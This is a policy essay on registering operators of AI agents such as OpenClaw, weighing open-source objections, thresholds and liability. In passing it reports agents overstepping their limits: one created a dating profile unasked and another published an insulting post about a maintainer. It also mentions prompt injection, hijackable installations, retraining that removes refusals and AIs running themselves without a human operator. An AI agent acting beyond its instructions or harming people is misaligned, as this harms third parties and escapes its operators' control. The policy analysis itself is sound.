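Model companies have the most power over an agent because they can read its instructions and stop it by closing an account. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began blocking customers from running other developers' agent programs on flat-rate subscriptions, starting with OpenClaw. According to The Next Web, one agent working all day could use $1,000 to $5,000 of computing on a $200-a-month plan. Customers could still pay for each use or move to another company. Axios' *Anthropic tightens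 Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reports that in May Anthropic let subscribers use outside agents again, with a separate monthly credit, while OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of its own coding agent. If only one model company required registration, it would probably lose customers to its rivals, so a rule would have to bind every model company.

That would be difficult, because many of these companies are abroad. OpenRouter's *OpenClaw* lists the models that OpenClaw users reach through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to hundreds of models. In early December 2026, eight of the ten most used came from Chinese companies and handled about 94 percent of the top ten's traffic. OpenRouter's customers may be unusually keen on cheap models, so other users might choose differently. A US rule would be hard to apply to DeepSeek in China, but it could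 require OpenRouter, an American company, to know who its customers are.

Hosting companies matter because many people rent the machines they call their own. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily for a year to find servers that ran Ollama, a popular program for self-hosting models, and accepted requests from anyone. The five networks with the most of these servers all belonged to cloud or hosting companies. This sample leans towards rented machines, though, because Ollama installed directly on a home computer accepts no outside connections unless the owner changes a setting.

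Payment services can already identify most of their customers. Hadfield and colleagues suggest restricting the transactions agents can make and agreeing on procedures for freezing rogue agents' accounts. But they warn that strict limits could push agents towards cryptocurrencies, which have no built-in way to identify users or reverse a payment. They also think extending identity checks across the economy would be onerous and hard to do uniformly.

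People who run websites can see a harmful act but often can't tell that an agent was involved. Amplifying's *OpenClaw*, from a site that tracks the public output of 44 agents, reports that no detectable signal identifies code on GitHub as OpenClaw's. This matters little if an agent posts through its operator's real account, which leads to the operator anyway, but the agent MJ Rathbun had its own account.

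### Running an open-weight model at home

If an operator runs an open-weight model at home, no model company has a log of what the agent did, and none can cut it off. OpenClaw's guide *Local models* warns that such models also run without the filters that hosting companies apply. The operator can also retrain the model, which may remove refusals that the developer built in.

Few hobbyists are likely to do this with a highly capable model. The guide recommends at least two top-specification Mac Studios, or graphics cards of similar power, at a cost of $30,000 or more. A single card with 24 gigabytes of memory handles only lighter tasks, and more slowly. The guide also advises people who run a model at home to keep a hosted one configured as a fallback. But cheaper setups exist, and NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* gives instructions for the company's consumer graphics cards. A small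 model is enough to write an insulting blog post, so the price is less of a barrier to harassment than to running a good assistant. As home hardware and small models improve, a rule that relied only on model companies would get weaker.

An agent on a private machine still has to use the internet to affect anyone else. A website it posts on would have the agent's internet address, which an internet provider can often match to a subscriber. Copyright owners have used court orders to get subscribers' names this way for more than twenty years. An agent on a home connection may therefore be easier to trace than one on a rented server in another country, if its operator has not tried to hide.

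### Anyone can delete an identifier

Open-source developers have raised four main objections that apply here. Proposals to register people who run agents are still new, so most of these objections come from earlier disputes about encryption, cybersecurity law and AI models.

One objection is that people who run open-source agents can remove an identifier from the code. The Free Software Foundation defines free software partly by the user's freedom to change a program so that it "does your computing as you wish". The OpenClaw Foundation expresses a similar idea with "Your agent, your machine, your rules", and OpenClaw's licence lets anyone modify and redistribute the code. A new licence that forbade removing an identifier would conflict with the usual definition of open source, which requires a licence to allow modifications.

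A law could still forbid people from removing an agent's identifier. The United States makes it a crime to remove a car's identification number, although anyone with the right tools can do it. But a police officer who inspects a car can see that the number is missing. When a request arrives without an identifier, a website's operator can't tell whether someone removed it, since most web requests never had one.

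Most people keep the default settings, so an identifier that is on by default would probably stay on for most users. Drone owners rarely added a broadcast module themselves, but nearly every new drone came with the equipment built in. OpenClaw already names itself in the requests it sends to some model companies, so its developers could add an identifier for websites too. Anyone who wanted a version without it would have to keep that version up to date, and OpenClaw published 106 releases in its first 230 days, about one every two days. The foundation has also convened a council on agent identity with outside organisations, so a default identifier seems realistic.

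The objection therefore applies mainly to people who want to hide. An identifier in open-source software would help sort out accidents and ordinary disputes, but would be weak evidence in a case of deliberate abuse.

### Duties on people who publish free software

Many developers of free software earn nothing from it and don't know who uses it. In 2023, the Python Software Foundation objected that the European Union's proposed Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, could make it liable for other companies' products that contained its code. Steinberger was in a similar position when OpenClaw became popular. On his personal site, steipete, he called it "my playground project" and wrote that he had never expected it to attract so much attention.

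It would also be hard to decide who the author is. Rudolph counts 933 contributors to the August release, of whom 569 (about 61 percent) were contributing for the first time. Someone who fixed a spelling mistake in a menu should not have to answer for a stranger's agent, and would probably stop contributing if the law required it.

The EU largely accepted this objection. The final Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, exempts free software that its makers do not supply commercially, and sets lighter duties for organisations that support open-source projects over the long term. These "stewards" must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but are exempt from the act's fines. The OpenClaw Foundation looks like such an organisation. Its first full-time team has ten people, and its donors include OpenAI and the University of Michigan. It could reasonably take on a duty to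 ship the software with an identifier switched on, whereas Steinberger alone could hardly have been expected to do so in November 2025.

This seems the strongest of the four objections. A legislature can answer it by exempting individual contributors and placing any duties on operators, large organisations and companies that charge for a service. The drawback is that a new program by a single author could spread to many thousands of people before any such organisation existed, as OpenClaw did.

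### Hobbyists and large firms

Developers also worry that regulation will drive out small projects and leave only large companies. A joint statement published by Mozilla in October 2023, and signed by the AI researchers Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and many others, warned that the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power and hurt competition. The statement was about AI models, but its argument also applies to agents. Steinberger accused Anthropic of trying to "lock out open source" when the company changed its billing in April. The change was a commercial decision, not a regulation, but it shows how much hobbyists depend on a few suppliers.

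A registration fee would probably deter very few of them. The Next Web estimates that an agent's tasks cost $0.50 to $2 each at Anthropic's new prices, so a $5 fee, like the one for drones, would equal the cost of about three to ten tasks. Some users reported that their total costs had risen 10- to 50-fold in April, which is a far bigger deterrent than any plausible registration fee.

The duties that come with registration could do much more damage. Suppose a rule requires each registered operator to pay for a $5,000 security audit. A company with a million customers would spend half a cent on each, but a hobbyist would pay the full amount alone and would almost certainly give up or not register. Even a free form would deter some people who don't want the government to know what they are experimenting with, but this objection has little force against a bare entry in a register. It is much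 stronger against heavier schemes, including those that would make hobbyists meet security standards written for companies.

Large companies may benefit from registration even if the rules treat everyone alike. If a shop has to check each agent's operator, it might admit only agents from a few well-known companies. A right to appeal against refusal would help only the hobbyists who cared enough to use it.

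### People who intend harm will not register

Phil Zimmermann, who released the free encryption program PGP in 1991, wrote that "If privacy is outlawed, only outlaws will have privacy". The same argument applies to registers, because a fraudster has no reason to enter a real name in one. Experience with other registers supports this. Jack Gerritsen allegedly resumed transmitting by radio without a licence after seven years in prison, and the designers of the drone register didn't expect smugglers to use it.

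A common reply is that failing to register would itself be an offence, and one easier to prove than fraud. But that helps only after investigators have found the person, and US constitutional law limits such offences. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the government could not punish a man for failing to register an illegal firearm, because registering would have forced him to incriminate himself. Congress then barred prosecutors from using registration information as evidence of past or present offences by the person who supplied it, and the Court upheld the new version of the law in 1971. A register of all agents would be less open to this challenge than one aimed mainly at people already breaking the law, but a legislature would be wise to include a similar protection.

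Registration can still hinder malicious operators if they need something that only registered operators can get. A fraudster who wants to take card payments has to pass the payment company's checks or borrow someone else's identity, which costs money and leaves evidence. Someone who only wants to post abuse needs much less. Hadfield and colleagues also raise the possibility of AIs that run themselves on poorly monitored machines. A duty on operators would have no effect on these AIs, because they would have no human principal to register.

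The objection is therefore correct about the register itself, but registration could still be useful, just as laws against theft are useful even though they don't stop every thief. Its usefulness depends on how much of the harm comes from people who would register.

### Careless operators

Much of the trouble with OpenClaw so far seems to come from carelessness and poor design. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) examined 162 security-related Reddit posts and 180 confirmed GitHub reports, identifying 521 weaknesses of 59 kinds. The sample includes only problems that users noticed and wrote about, so it can't show how common such problems are. *Agents Unleashed* blames the early problems on a combination of insecure design, an open-ended system and inexperienced users. One of OpenClaw's own maintainers warned that the project was "far too dangerous" for anyone who did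 not understand how to run a command line.

Carelessness can also affect other people. In February 2026, a computer science student found that his OpenClaw agent had created a dating profile for him and was screening potential matches, although he had not told it to. He had set the agent up to explore what it could do and to connect to platforms made for agents, such as the social network Moltbook. Anyone the profile misled could have traced it fairly easily, because it described a real person.

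Much of the risk exists by the time the operator finishes installing the agent. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) studied users' descriptions of their experiences and found that they worried mostly about which files, passwords and networks the agent could reach. They decided what it could reach during setup. One user complained that the default settings had left the agent's control panel open to anyone who found its internet address. *ASTELD* cites reports that outsiders could have taken over more than 15,000 installations by known methods.

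If someone else takes control of a careless operator's agent, the identifier will lead to the operator instead of the person controlling it, much as a stolen car's plate leads to its owner. This is still useful because the operator can switch the agent off, but a court or regulator should not treat the register entry as proof of who gave the orders.

Even careful people can install something harmful. Xiong and Zhang found that about 78 percent of the skills in OpenClaw's registry had no stars or comments. Three automated scanners check the skills, but their results differed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills all three covered. In a sample judged by two reviewers, the best scanner caught about 61 percent of the skills the reviewers flagged, and the worst caught about 22 percent. Better checks on skills and safer default settings would help far more than registering operators, which would do nothing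 about this problem.

A register could at least give the authorities a way to warn people about flaws. Developers can often fix a flaw with an update, but users don't always install it. Xu and colleagues followed Ollama servers with five known flaws and found that between 0.43 and 2.90 percent of the internet addresses running a vulnerable version upgraded in place. The true rate is probably higher, because some owners may have upgraded and come back at a different address. Still, the result suggests that many owners either never hear about a flaw or ignore it. An email from a regulator might reach some of them, though Xu and colleagues propose the simpler option of having cloud companies notify their own customers, which needs no register but misses machines at home.

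There is no sign that the operator in the matplotlib case set out to hurt Shambaugh, but they had taken some care to avoid being identified, using models from several companies. People like this might register if GitHub required it, but probably not otherwise.

How many harmful incidents a register could help trace depends on the proportion caused by careless rather than malicious operators. Suppose that 60 percent of careless operators would register and 5 percent of malicious ones. If careless operators caused 80 of every 100 incidents and malicious operators caused the other 20, the register would list the responsible person for 49 of the 100 (48 careless and 1 malicious). If each group caused 50, it would list the responsible person for about 33. Both figures are upper limits on how many incidents anyone could trace, because a victim would also need an identifier that led to the right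 entry. Nobody has measured the actual proportions, and the malicious incidents may be more serious.

### Thresholds, exemptions and liability

To spare most hobbyists, legislators could require registration only above a certain level of risk, exempt anyone who runs an agent as a hobby, or require no registration and instead hold operators liable for the harm their agents do. The table applies each approach to four agents.

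| Agent | Threshold set by risk | Exemption for hobbyists | Liability without registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts its owner's files | No registration | No registration | The owner bears any loss |
| Publishes criticism from its own account | Registration only if publishing counts as risky | No registration | The operator is liable for libel, if the victim can find them |
| Trades shares with its owner's savings | Registration, which the broker can check | No registration | The broker already knows its customer |
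| Sends invoices for a freelancer | Registration if it can take payments | Registration | Customers usually know whom to sue |

Hadfield and colleagues favour stricter requirements for riskier activities, such as opening bank accounts, renting AI chips and synthesising biological materials. This targets the burden well, but the law has to define risk in a way that operators can understand. The software's capability is a poor measure, because the same copy of OpenClaw can turn on a lamp or trade shares. Its technical permissions are not much better. Xiong and Zhang found signs of privileged access, such as running commands or using passwords, in 85 percent of the skills they could read. Their search for telltale words overstates what the skills do, but a threshold based on permissions would probably still apply to nearly every operator.

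A threshold based on what the agent can do to other people looks more workable. The law could require operators to register if their agent can spend money or contact strangers from its own account. Operators already choose whether to allow these things during setup, so the software could display a notice then that they need to register. Agents that add to their own capabilities might cross the threshold later without their operators noticing, which is a reason to have the bank or platform check as well.

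None of the activities that Hadfield and colleagues mention would have covered MJ Rathbun, the agent in the matplotlib case, because it did its damage with a blog post. A law that counted publishing as risky would cover it, but would also make people register with the government before their agents could express an opinion, and US courts would probably reject that requirement. A legislature may have to leave publishing out and let platforms set their own conditions.

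An exemption for hobbyists is easier to explain and gives the most protection to people who experiment at home. The EU already exempts personal, non-professional users from parts of its AI Act. But harm does not depend on whether the operator makes a profit. The exemption would cover the matplotlib operator and a person whose agent gambles with borrowed money, while a freelancer whose agent sends three invoices a month would have to register. The line between hobbyists and professionals will also get harder to draw as OpenClaw adds features for companies and people use the same agent at work and at home.

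Liability without registration costs harmless operators nothing and needs no new agency. But it sometimes fails, as the economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984, because people have too little reason to take care if they could not pay for the harm they cause or are unlikely to be sued. Both problems apply to private operators. If an operator would owe $20,000 in damages but has only a 5 percent chance of being found, the expected cost is $1,000. If platforms asked for an identifier and this raised the chance to 40 percent, the expected cost would be $8,000 under the same liability rules.

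I think a threshold is the best of the three options for agents that handle money, because banks and brokers can check registration, and a small monthly allowance could exempt people who only let an agent order groceries. Liability is the safer basis for agents that only publish, but it does little for a victim like Shambaugh unless the platform keeps some way to reach the operator. A general exemption for hobbyists would add very little, since it would mainly benefit people whose agents spend more than the allowance.
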